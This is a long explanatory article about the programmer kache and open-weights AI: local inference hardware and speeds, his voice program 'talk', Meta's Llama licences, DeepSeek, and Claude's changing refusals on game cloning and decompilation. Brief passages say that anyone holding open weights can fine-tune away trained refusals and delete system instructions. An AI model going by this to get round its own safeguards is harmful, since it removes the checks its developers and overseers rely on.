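# kache (@yacineMTB) on open-weights models and running AI locally

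## Who kache is and what his record consists of

kache is the name under which the software engineer Yacine Brahimi posts on X, where his handle is @yacineMTB. He has worked at the payments company Stripe and at X itself, and he founded Dingboard, an online image editor for making memes. In 2026 he describes his interests as reinforcement learning (training software by trial, error and reward), robots, embedded hardware and simulators. He has a large technical audience, and among much else he has used it to cheer on AI models that anyone can download and run at home.

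People have long argued about whether those models should be released. Those in favour think a few companies should not control a technology this powerful. Those who worry about release point out that no one can recall a file once thousands of strangers have copied it. kache is a programmer who builds things with models. Most of what he has said in this argument is a sentence or two long and often a joke, so it takes some care to establish what he thinks.

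### Career and projects

kache left Stripe to build Dingboard, according to the notes for AI Rebels' *Dingboard ft. Yacine Brahimi*, a podcast episode. They give his own description of the product: a free, AI-powered meme editor "that doesn't suck". Another interview, Turpentine Media's *The King of Ding*, also introduces him as its founder. He told the origin story himself in June 2025 on TBPN, a live daily talk show about technology. He had been making memes in a diagramming tool meant for software engineers, the tool started stamping a watermark on them, and he went off and wrote a replacement. By the time of the interview a subscription cost $12.99 a month, and he put peak revenue at roughly $10,000 a month. When the hosts asked why he had never raised $15 million for it, he answered that raising money and managing people sounded lame, and that he could serve a million users with the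 hardware he already had.

He had just left X when he gave that interview. He told the hosts that he had joined the company because bugs in the app annoyed him, that he spent his time there fixing them, and that he did not work on AI. Because X merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI while he was there, a reader could mistake him for a former insider at an AI laboratory. He knows the subject as a heavy user who writes his own tools. This makes him a good source on questions such as whether a model is fast enough to code with, but a much weaker one on what malicious people might do with the most capable models.

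He planned to work on robots after X. On TBPN he showed a prototype he called the Dingbot, built from 3D-printed parts, a motor and a microcontroller that costs about three dollars. He talked about using reinforcement learning to control simple machines, such as one that would pull dandelions out of a lawn. He was not interested in humanoid robots. The interests he lists in 2026 closely match that account.

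### Weights, open weights, open source and closed models

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, until the model gets good at predicting the next token. Training is expensive, and the weights are what it produces. Anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model and alter it.

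The developer of an open-weights model publishes the model's weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and offers access only through its own service. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), which covers Meta's plan to open the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2, explains that the company releases the trained parameters and anyone may then download, inspect and modify them. The article also calls the new Meta models "open-source". Nearly everyone uses the term this way, including kache's circle on X, but it blurs a real difference between open weights and open source.

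A strictly open-source model comes with the code, the information about its training data and the licence that people need to study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. While it was still drafting a definition for AI, it clarified that both models and their weights must meet open-source standards, according to *Redefining what counts as open source AI*. Most famous "open" models don't meet the strict definition. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, treats openness as a matter of degree. According to the index, Meta markets its Llama models as open source although very little apart from the weights is open, while OLMo, from the research laboratory AllenAI, is much more open. Writing for the index, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) judged the Chinese developer DeepSeek's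 models "at best" open weights, because DeepSeek had kept back its training data and crucial parts of its training process.

kache complained on TBPN that coding models use too many "if" statements, which let a program choose between actions. To see the difference, suppose a programmer wants a model to use fewer of them.

If the model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closed, he can ask it to stop or pay for whatever customization Google sells. Google holds the weights and can change the model at any time without consulting him. If the model is Llama 3, he can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of code he likes. This changes the weights themselves, and he can keep the altered copy indefinitely. He still cannot trace where the habit came from, because Meta has not released the training data. To do that, he would need a model that is open source in the strict sense.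 He could then examine how its makers chose the training code, remove the offending part and, with a great deal of money for computing, retrain the model from scratch.

Fine-tuning removes a model's refusals by the same method as its "if" statements, and the misuse objection starts from that fact.

A provider can also withdraw a closed model. Techsoma Africa, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Anthropic had suspended access to two of its flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a directive from the US government. Developers who had built products on either model had to find a replacement. A directive could not cut off access in the same way to a model people had already downloaded. Whether that is reassuring or worrying depends on the model and who has it.

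### Code, interviews and posts

An open-weights model can still run on someone else's servers, as it does in kache's published code. His GitHub account, yacineMTB, includes *llm.nvim*, his personal version of another programmer's plugin for the text editor Neovim. The plugin sends selected text to a language model and pastes back the reply. His settings, which date from 2024 or later to judge by the model versions in them, assign one pair of keys to Llama 3 70B, an open-weights model, and one pair each to two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama runs on the servers of Groq, a company that hosts models on its own chips. He therefore reaches all three models over the internet, through companies that could cut him off. Because Llama's weights are open, other companies can host the same model, and he could switch to one of them. But the repository is not evidence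 that he runs his models locally.

His account on TBPN a year or so later was similar. He coded mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was cheaper and faster than the alternatives and good enough for the ordinary web programming he was doing. He had also written a small server that could pass his requests to several companies' models. If Claude and OpenAI's models were both down, he could fall back on DeepSeek, an open-weights model, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. A person can want open models to exist and improve while using whichever model does today's work best, so this doesn't make him a hypocrite. But his daily habits, at least in mid-2025, are poor evidence for any claim that open models had caught up.

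He had not released that server either. He said people would start posting issues and he had no interest in fixing them, and joked that he was pulling up the ladder behind him. In the README of his *llm.nvim*, he likewise says he "will not look at issues or comments". Yet in the same part of the interview he came closest to stating a philosophy of open technology. He argued that the best software you can get is software you can read, understand and change, and that the best software for you is what you wrote yourself, because you can fix whatever annoys you. A reader could easily extend this argument to open weights, but he was talking about a text editor.

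Some of his other code is popular. SourcePulse's *dingllm.nvim*, a page on a site that summarizes GitHub projects, lists 867 stars (user bookmarks) for his plugin that connects Neovim to outside model providers. SourcePulse's *talk* lists 592 stars for his program that holds a spoken conversation on the user's own computer. The *talk* program is far more relevant to local AI because it is the kind of software he recommends.

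The interviews are mostly useful for biography. The Turpentine Media conversation lasts well over an hour, and its chapter list includes memes, writing on Twitter, AI spam filters and the future of anime. One chapter, about seven minutes long, is titled "The decentralization of culture". That may be related to a belief in spreading AI widely, but a chapter title chosen by a podcast's producers is weak evidence of his politics.

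kache's record also includes his posts and a blog for subscribers. One early post survives in full because the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in *New entry into the podcast space* (2022). In the post, dated 31 December 2022, kache announced a script that collected a week of posts from an account that shares new AI papers, followed the links, downloaded the papers, extracted their introductions and conclusions, used OpenAI's GPT to turn them into a dialogue and generated a podcast from the result. The post is typical of a large part of his output, in which he presents something he made and lists the steps. The script relies on a closed model, and kache doesn't say in the post who should control such models.

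### How much of his posting concerns open models

A June 2026 profile of kache on the news site Digg gives a rough measure of what he posts about. Digg's software sorted 200 of his recent posts by topic. LLM agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools) came first with 29.5%, and CUDA inference (running trained models on Nvidia's graphics chips) had 7.4%. The profile listed eight topics, none of them open weights or AI policy.

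The figures are less exact than they look. Fourteen posts out of 200 would be 7.0% and fifteen would be 7.5%, so to get 7.4% Digg must have used some other base or weighting, perhaps counting only the posts its software could classify. The period is also uncertain. kache told TBPN that he could not stop posting, so 200 posts may cover a few weeks or a few days. A big model release or a fight over regulation could make the next 200 quite different.

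The categories also don't separate open models from closed ones. A programmer needs a model's weights to write his own code for running it on a graphics card, so a post filed under CUDA inference may well be about an open model even if it never uses the word "open". A post about agents could concern either kind. The categories record topics but not attitudes, so a furious defence of open models and a passing joke about them would count the same. Still, the profile is decent evidence that in the early summer of 2026 kache was posting mainly as an engineer, about making models do things, and that campaigning for open weights was at most a small part of his posting.

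### Reading a poster who jokes

TBPN's hosts asked him where he draws the line between provoking people and meaning it. He replied that he really believes his "rage baits", and that this is what makes people so angry. Even so, not everything he says should be read literally or as a considered forecast. In the same conversation, he called himself a "conversion god" and predicted that his unreleased coding tool would probably kill Cursor, a popular commercial editor, if he ever published it. He also mentioned receiving a share of X's advertising revenue, so a post that stirs people up can earn him money whether or not he means it.

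The best test of whether kache means a remark is whether he repeats it. In the interview he called YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of very short videos, the real AI risk. Taken alone, the remark could be a joke at the expense of people who worry about AI, a sincere complaint, or both. Later, while praising YouTube as a place to learn, he brought up Shorts again unprompted and begged the company to stop. It is safe to conclude that he dislikes Shorts, but not that he ranks them above every other danger from AI, which is a much bigger claim that he made only once, for a laugh.

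The same standard works for his posts on open models. A point counts as his view if he has made it in his own words on separate occasions or acted on it by writing code. A one-liner he never returns to is a joke, which may or may not reflect a belief. Words in a screenshot or quotation marks belong to whoever wrote them. A repost shows only that he found something worth sharing, since people on X often share things they think are wrong or merely funny. Dates also matter, because praise for an open model in 2024 doesn't show what he thinks of the models of 2026.

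Machine-written text needs a further check. Digg's summaries of his posts can point a reader to a subject he has discussed, but they are in software's words, not his, and can easily present a joke as a serious position. The TBPN transcript records his speech, but it was produced by a speech recognizer that spells his first name "Yaxine" in one line and "Yassine" in another.

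## How a model runs on a personal computer, and what kache built

kache's program *talk* holds a spoken conversation without any company's server taking part, which means that the user's own computer has to run the language model. Whether a computer can do that depends mostly on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory. Two short formulas give a decent estimate for almost any machine and model.

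### From download to reply

The user starts by downloading the weights, which come as one or more very large files. Developers commonly publish each weight, or parameter, in 16 bits. The space the weights take up is easy to work out:

memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. Many graphics cards have less than that, so the next step is usually quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. To reach 4 bits, software typically divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. The same model then needs 3.5 GB. At 4 bits, the rounding usually makes the model only slightly worse. Most people download a copy that somebody else has already quantized.

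Real files are a little larger than the formula gives. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He lists the full model at 55.6 GB and his copy at 16.8 GB, while the formula gives 54 GB and 13.5 GB. The smaller file averages about 5 bits per weight because it also stores the scales, and its format keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

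Willison ran the model with llama.cpp, a free program by Georgi Gerganov. Its README, ggml-org's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*, explains how to install it with a package manager and start a model with one command. The program loads the weights into memory, ideally on the graphics card.

The weights can't use all of that memory, because the model also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, budgeted roughly 7 GB of a 24 GB card for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the supporting software, which left room for a 4-bit model of about 27 billion parameters. On a 32 GB card the limit was about 40 billion. Some newer models need far less memory for the conversation. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and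 Copeland, 2026), by two developers at the software firm Caktus, describes a 35-billion-parameter model that runs on a 32 GB card with a conversation limit of 262,144 tokens. At Epoch's 2025 rate, a conversation that long would have taken over 200 GB.

Once the weights are in memory, the model processes the user's prompt and writes a reply. It can process many prompt tokens at once, so the limit there is how fast the chip calculates. It has to write the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token the chip must read the weights out of memory again, since it has room for only a tiny fraction of them itself. This sets a ceiling:

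highest possible speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In *Frontier AI at Home*, Cheema (2026), who works at EXO, a company that makes software for running large models on home computers, put the bandwidth of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, at about 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, and that of a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory at about 0.8. Willison's 16.8 GB file could therefore run at no more than about 90 to 120 tokens per second on the card and 48 on the Mac. Quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. The full 55.6 GB version could run at no more than 14 tokens per second on the Mac, and it wouldn't fit on the card.

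### Mixture of experts

A dense model such as Qwen3.6-27B uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The computer reads only those blocks, so the model can run much faster than a dense model of the same size. It needs just as much memory, because the next token may use any of the other experts.

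GLM 5.2, a large open-weights model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is an example. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that it has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits the weights take up 372 GB, which fits on a 512 GB Mac Studio. The Mac has to read 20 GB of weights for each token, which limits it to 40 tokens per second. With a dense model of the same size, it would have to read all 372 GB for each token and could write only about two tokens per second, which is too slow for most purposes.

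The trick isn't enough for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits. The weights alone would fill 59 graphics cards of 24 GB each, and an ordinary gaming computer has one card. Three of the big Mac Studios could also hold it. Using only a few of the weights per token doesn't reduce the total, and even at 2 bits the model would need 700 GB.

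### kache's *talk*

kache last updated *talk* in June 2023, a few months after the release of Llama gave hobbyists a capable model to run. It joins three existing programs. Speech from the microphone goes into whisper.cpp, which turns it into text. llama.cpp takes the text and writes a reply, and a program called Piper speaks the reply aloud. All three run on one machine, so the conversation works offline and no developer can monitor it.

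SourcePulse describes the design of *talk* as event-based. Each part of the program waits for a particular message, such as notice that new text has arrived, then does its job and sends a message of its own. The programmer can then replace one part, such as the voice, without rewriting the rest. *talk* can also draw a diagram of its events, which helps the programmer find where a chain of programs has stalled. kache evidently likes the approach, since his later editor plugin, *dingllm.nvim*, is also event-driven. SourcePulse contrasts this with the timed loops of other plugins, which can leave a program stuck.

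The basic idea predated kache's program. In *LLaMA voice chat, with Whisper and Siri TTS*, Willison (2023) reported in March of that year that Gerganov had already combined Llama, whisper.cpp and the Mac's built-in speech command into an offline assistant. Gerganov also wrote whisper.cpp and llama.cpp, the hardest parts of kache's program. whisper.cpp includes a version of this assistant as an example, and its sample command loads a 13-billion-parameter Llama at 4 bits, or about 6.5 GB by the formula. kache added the event system that connects the parts and chose a speech program that doesn't depend on a Mac.

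According to SourcePulse, kache warned in the README that *talk* takes "elbow grease" and is meant for people comfortable with "hacking things together". The user has to compile whisper.cpp and llama.cpp, install Piper and several other tools, and find the weights separately. llama.cpp adopted its current file format in August 2023, so the version kache built on probably can't open a model published today. SourcePulse also found no licence in the README. Unless kache grants one elsewhere, anyone can read the code but nobody has clear permission to reuse it, so *talk* isn't strictly open source.

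*talk* is still the best evidence that kache cares about local AI, because he built it when the work was awkward and the models were weak. It doesn't show how he runs models now, since his later editor plugins connect to companies' servers. But *dingllm.nvim* accepts any service that uses OpenAI's request format, and McNulty and Copeland's workstation offers its models in the same format, so someone could use the plugin with models running on their own machine.

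kache also posts about CUDA inference, to judge by Digg's topic count, but the count doesn't reveal which card he would buy or how large a model he thinks people should run at home.

Much of the subject is about getting closer to the speed ceiling. A graphics chip works through small programs called kernels, and starting each one takes a moment. At 150 tokens per second, each token must be produced in under 7 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds of starting kernels slows the model considerably. Cheema's team found this problem in a Qwen model on Apple's chips and made it 30% faster by merging kernels. CUDA programmers do similar work on Nvidia's cards.

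### Speed and cost in late 2026

*llama.cpp's MoE Cache on a 3060* (Bartlett, 2026) reports the best test of a cheap machine. Bartlett ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. His computer had an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card with 12 GB of memory, along with an old four-core processor and 32 GB of ordinary memory. The 4-bit model file was 22 GB, nearly twice what the card can hold.

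llama.cpp gets round this by leaving some experts in the computer's main memory. In Bartlett's best simple setup, 24 of the model's 40 layers kept their experts there, and it wrote about 37 tokens per second. Whenever a token needed one of those experts, the computer could copy it to the card at about 8 GB per second or let the main processor do the calculation, reading from memory at about 25. These are the same bandwidth limits as before, only with much smaller numbers.

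He then tried a new feature that keeps recently used experts in spare memory on the graphics card. By itself, this raised the speed by about 5%. When he also had the processor handle most of the experts missing from the card, the speed rose to 55.7 tokens per second, or 1.48 times the baseline. Both speeds are several times faster than most people read. He had published a prediction of 1.1 to 1.3 times the baseline beforehand, which was too low. He added the faster setup after seeing his first results, so the exact gain should be treated with a little caution.

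Larger and faster setups cost much more. The programmer antirez, who develops DwarfStar, a program for running models on such machines, has reported how fast two of DeepSeek's models run on Apple computers.

| Machine | Model | Approximate cost | Tokens per second | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop with RTX 3060, 12 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | $500 for a similar build | 37 to 56 | Bartlett |
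| Workstation with RTX 5090, 32 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4.5-bit | under $2,500 for the card in 2025 | 200 to 250 | McNulty and Copeland; price from Epoch AI |
| MacBook M5 Max, 128 GB | DeepSeek v4 Flash, 2-bit | "6-7k" | 35 to 40 | antirez |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | DeepSeek v4 PRO, 2-bit | "~12k" | 10 to 13 | antirez |
| Several 512 GB Mac Studios | GLM-5.1 or similar | $40,000 | 20 | Cheema |

McNulty and Copeland don't say which of their two models reaches 200 to 250 tokens per second, but it is presumably the mixture of experts, which they describe as more than twice as fast as their dense model. It has 3 billion active parameters at 4.5 bits each, so generating a token requires reading about 1.7 GB, which limits that card to around 900 to 1,200 tokens per second. They get perhaps a quarter of that, so kernel programmers still have plenty of room to improve the speed.

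Cheema's row is an estimate for planning a purchase, and he thinks people used to cloud services expect closer to 50 tokens per second. antirez fits a very large model onto one machine by quantizing it to 2 bits. He says DeepSeek's models hold up very well under this, and that he had the larger one write a C compiler. That is impressive, but it is one demonstration, and he gives no benchmark scores.

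The table also leaves out the wait before the reply starts. antirez's Mac Studio processes a prompt at 150 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token prompt, normal for a coding agent reading a project, would take more than two minutes. His laptop, running the smaller model at about 500 tokens per second, would need 40 seconds. Cheema points out that software can store the results for parts of the prompt that don't change, but a new document still has to be processed in full.

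The two men disagree about future prices. Cheema thinks a fast home machine that runs nearly the best models could cost about $5,000 within eighteen months. antirez sees "almost zero hope" of cheaper Nvidia systems and doubts that Apple will soon release a better Mac Studio, because memory is scarce. The shortage is serious enough that the 512 GB version is no longer on sale, according to Cheema himself. His forecast relies mainly on better models and software, and the recent record supports him on that point.

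### How far home-sized models trail the best

The usual figure for how far local models trail the best models comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis. Epoch compared the best open-weights models small enough for Nvidia's top gaming card with the best models of any kind, fitting a trend line to each group's scores and measuring how many months apart the lines were. The gap was between six and seven and a half months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a composite index, and about twelve months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch cautioned that the gap in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. It counted only models that fit entirely on the card, and estimated that an arrangement like Bartlett's would have narrowed the gap modestly.

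Epoch AI hasn't published a newer figure for home hardware. Its later estimates, listed in *Open-weight models*, cover open models of any size, including ones that need a rack of servers. Epoch put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four by May 2026. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

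A model that fits on a gaming card is unlikely to beat the best open model of any size, so these figures are a minimum for its lag. In 2025 the size limit seems to have added between three and nine months to the general lag. If it still does, home-sized models in late 2026 are about seven to thirteen months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks, and further behind on private ones. This estimate is rough because it combines different measures, but "about a year" is probably fair.

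But the same card keeps getting more useful. Osman, whose company Osmantic helps people run models on their own hardware, says he once ran Llama 2 on an RTX 3090 and now runs 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same card. He predicts that by late 2027 a single 32 GB card will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2. He cites research on 51 open models which found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every three and a half months. At that rate, shrinking from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on such a card would take about fifteen months, so his date fits the trend. But the research used standard benchmarks, which are a poor measure of how well models handle long coding jobs, and small models still lag in some areas. Qwen3.6-27B beats a much larger Qwen model on some coding tests but loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

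How much a year's lag matters depends on the work. Cheema argues that once a model transcribes speech or summarizes email well enough, extra intelligence adds little, so most everyday uses may eventually move onto home machines. He still uses Anthropic's Opus and other cloud services himself, and he says his home cluster gets little use.

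## The argument that open models spread power

Anyone who chooses a home-sized model over the best cloud service gives up roughly a year of progress. One reason to accept the loss is political, because no company or government stands between the user and the model. Supporters of open release have built a wider argument on this:

1. Capable AI gives power to the people who can use it.
2. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and a government can overrule the developer.
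3. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.
4. Releasing weights therefore limits how tightly a few companies or a government can control AI.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made this case at length in his 2023 essay "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", which opposed proposals to license the development of powerful models. People with full access to a model can do much more with it than people who use it through a restricted service, so he expected licensing to give a huge advantage to whoever kept full access. If AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared, he thought this imbalance could itself be catastrophic. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

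His argument gets stronger as models improve, but so does the worry about release, since attackers gain power along with everyone else.

kache's record contains pieces of the argument but not the whole of it. His praise on TBPN for software that people can change was about a text editor. Two remarks attributed to him in October 2026 come closer. In one, he credits DeepSeek with speeding up technology. In the other, he reports that Claude has begun to accept decompilation requests it used to refuse, and competition from DeepSeek is the suggested reason. Both attributions are paraphrases without his exact words, so they don't meet the standard for calling something his view, and either could be a joke.

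The remark about Claude bears on who holds power because it implies that an open model can lead a closed developer to loosen its rules for everybody, including people who never download the model. That would be an important addition to the argument, and it is worth testing regardless of who came up with it. The remark about speeding up technology, even taken at face value, has little to do with who holds power.

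### Who sets the rules for a closed model

In late October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions its coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model Opus 5.5, steering it away from recreating someone else's game. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, confirmed the change in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. He said that using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks the company's usage policy, and that work on original games should continue as before.

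Those two sentences caused trouble for people who thought they were doing nothing wrong. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude Code began refusing the work. Anthropic's support bot told the developer that the policy covered all customers without exception, and the tool's changelog didn't mention a new rule.

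Someone who runs an open-weights model at home writes those instructions himself, can delete any sentence he dislikes, and can fine-tune away any refusal the developer trained into the weights. So the claim about closed models is correct. Anthropic could change what its customers were able to do, quickly and without asking them. A government can do so too, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

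But a company can have control over a model without abusing it. Anthropic had an ordinary legal reason for its rule, and one commenter on the developer's complaint saw no difference between the wargames and any other reverse-engineered copy. A reader who agrees may be glad that someone could stop the wargames.

### Whether DeepSeek loosened Claude's rules

Decompiling a program means turning its machine instructions back into code a programmer can read, usually to see how it works or to change it. The remark about Claude was probably accurate when it appeared. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a few weeks in which people used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to reverse-engineer the software in their own devices. They put new operating systems on smart TVs and revived gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned. DeepSeek was also competing hard that month. It updated its V4.1-Flash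 model on the weekend of 17 October and published the software behind its service three days later.

But by early November, a user of a Discord server devoted to the hobby was complaining that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything", and others there had met the same refusals. Someone who had used Codex on Samsung TVs reported that OpenAI had banned their account. This counts against the competition theory. DeepSeek was still available, so if it had pushed Anthropic into accepting these requests in October, it should have kept doing so in November.

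Anthropic may never have decided to allow decompilation, and its filters may have let it through by accident. A closed developer's filters have to sort a huge number of requests, many of them borderline, and a new model or a small adjustment can unintentionally change which ones they block. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called his company's blocks "mostly accidental" and said it had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex.

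One person's experience is also a poor guide to a company's policy. The wargame developer reported that Claude Code kept doing the work for a while after the new instruction arrived, so anyone in that position would have got the date of the policy change wrong. It began refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects, and it then kept refusing in new sessions on the same code.

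Better evidence would be a test that sends the same requests to the same version of Claude before and after a DeepSeek release, or a statement from Anthropic that competition was its reason. Without such evidence, the timing is best treated as a coincidence.

Customers have some influence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reports that Claude will now offer to build an original game in the genre the user asked for. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) covers an earlier retreat in June. Public complaints probably explain these reversals better than competition from DeepSeek does, although a complaint has more influence when the customer can leave. Some people locked out of reverse engineering told Koebler's site they were leaving for other models. Koebler expects the hobby to move to open, local and uncensored models,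 which he regrets because most people who could benefit will find them harder to use.

### Llama and the limits of a downloaded copy

Meta's Llama models offer the longest record of what a release does and doesn't guarantee. In February 2023, Meta offered the first one to researchers who applied, for noncommercial use only. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down but never got the model back, which clearly supports the claim that a developer can't recall weights.

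Outsiders quickly did things with the model that Meta had not. Meta's code required Nvidia hardware. Gerganov hacked together the first version of llama.cpp in an evening, and Willison used it to run the 7-billion-parameter Llama on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Willison credits llama.cpp with starting the local model movement.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed commercial use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later recalled that the leadership debated every week whether the model should be open, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

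The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release to ask Meta for permission, and it banned everyone from using Llama's output to improve a rival language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped that ban, provided that the new model carried "Llama" in its name. With Llama 4, in April 2025, it withheld the licence from people and companies based in the European Union. A European business could still download and run the weights, but it had no right to do so, and because companies have to worry about lawsuits, holding a copy protects them less than it protects a hobbyist.

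Meta's reasons for openness were partly commercial, and they changed. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling investors in January 2025 that Llama 3 was supposed to make open models competitive with closed ones and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead", which it didn't. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. Willison also finds it credible that Meta calls Llama "open source" partly because the EU's AI Act has special exemptions for models that qualify as open source.

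Then, in 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and Willison said Meta was "back in the open weights game". The company also plans to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2. As of late 2026, Meta seems to decide model by model, so outsiders can't be sure the next one will be open.

Muse Glimmer is better evidence of competition than anything in the Claude episode. In April 2025, Willison (2025) argued that Llama's "janky" licence was now a liability because developers could choose Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen instead. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard one that lets people use, change and share the model with very few conditions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is nearly the same size, has the same licence. Meta may have had other reasons for choosing this licence, but the choice is what one would expect if competition among open developers were improving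 the terms.

### The objection from computing power and goodwill

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West gave the best-known reply to the power argument in a 2024 *Nature* article, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accept that people benefit from being able to inspect, reuse and build on open models, but argue that making a new model takes large amounts of computing power, data and labour, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also control the main tools for building AI and can use outsiders' free improvements in their own products. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI.

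Llama partly supports this argument, because anyone who downloaded Llama 2 can still run it, and it works as well as it did in 2023. But hardly anyone would choose it today, and Osman has moved on to Qwen. When a downloaded model becomes outdated, its owner has to rely on some wealthy company to publish a replacement.

The reply is that outsiders can keep what they have and alter it, sometimes substantially. llama.cpp is an example. Meta's *Open-source AI*, a promotional page that describes open AI as levelling the playing field, gives a more modest example, an agricultural research project that uses models such as Llama to identify insects, diseases and weeds that reduce crop yields. Those researchers couldn't have trained Llama themselves, but they can adapt it for as long as they like, and Meta can't raise the price.

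DeepSeek is the most striking case. In Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief*, LeCun credits DeepSeek's rise partly to open research and open-source work, including Llama and PyTorch, Meta's toolkit for building AI models. If he is right, Meta's openness helped create a serious rival to Meta, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness only entrenches incumbents. Still, DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, so power spread from one rich company to another.

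### DeepInfer

DeepSeek gives away more than most developers, so it is a good test of how much the shortage of computing power reduces the benefit. On 20 October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. The company wanted to "make AI more affordable", according to a post quoted in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026).

DeepInfer's code is free, but almost nobody has the machines to run it. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that it runs one model, V4.1-Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips or Nvidia's SM100 chips, the data-centre version of Blackwell. The RTX 5090 uses a different version of Blackwell and isn't listed. The smallest setup that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 chips for processing prompts and 64 for generating replies. DeepSeek also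 hasn't released the code that manages stored conversation data or the code that shares work among machines. It says both are too closely tied to its internal systems, but it has published a blog post explaining how they work.

For a person with one graphics card, the ideas in the release are the useful part. One is a version of speculative decoding in which a small, fast model guesses the next five tokens and the main model checks the most likely guesses together. This is faster than writing the tokens one by one. Skipping the unlikely guesses cuts the number of tokens to check by about 30%, and DeepSeek estimates that this raises its total output by 4% to 7%. Programmers of home software can copy the method without running the released code.

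Outsiders have also run DeepSeek's models on much smaller machines than DeepInfer supports. Willison lists the July 2026 version of V4-Flash at 167 GB, but antirez runs a V4 Flash model on his 128 GB laptop, and he didn't need DeepSeek's help or approval. Such laptops are expensive, though. Tao of Mac (2026), a blog whose author has spent two years getting language models to run on tiny computers, describes a "serious rift" opening between people who can get good hardware and people who can't.

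The main beneficiaries of DeepInfer are probably companies that host models for others. That still spreads power to some extent, because a customer whom one host bans or overcharges can get the same model from another. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*, Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen models at Alibaba, says one advantage of open models is avoiding price monopolies. Wright found DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter at $0.12 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $50, over 400 times as much. GPT-6 Astra is more capable, so the price difference overstates DeepSeek's advantage, but the weaker model is good enough for plenty of work.

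kache's fallback to DeepSeek through OpenRouter in 2025 was this kind of use. He didn't need a data centre, only a choice of companies that had one.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Many of the strongest open-weights models now come from China. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed close to the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models when it came out in July, which led some people in Silicon Valley to fear that the gap between the US and China had shrunk to weeks. An American who switches from Claude to Kimi or DeepSeek no longer has to follow Anthropic's rules, but he depends on a Chinese company and the Chinese government for the next version.

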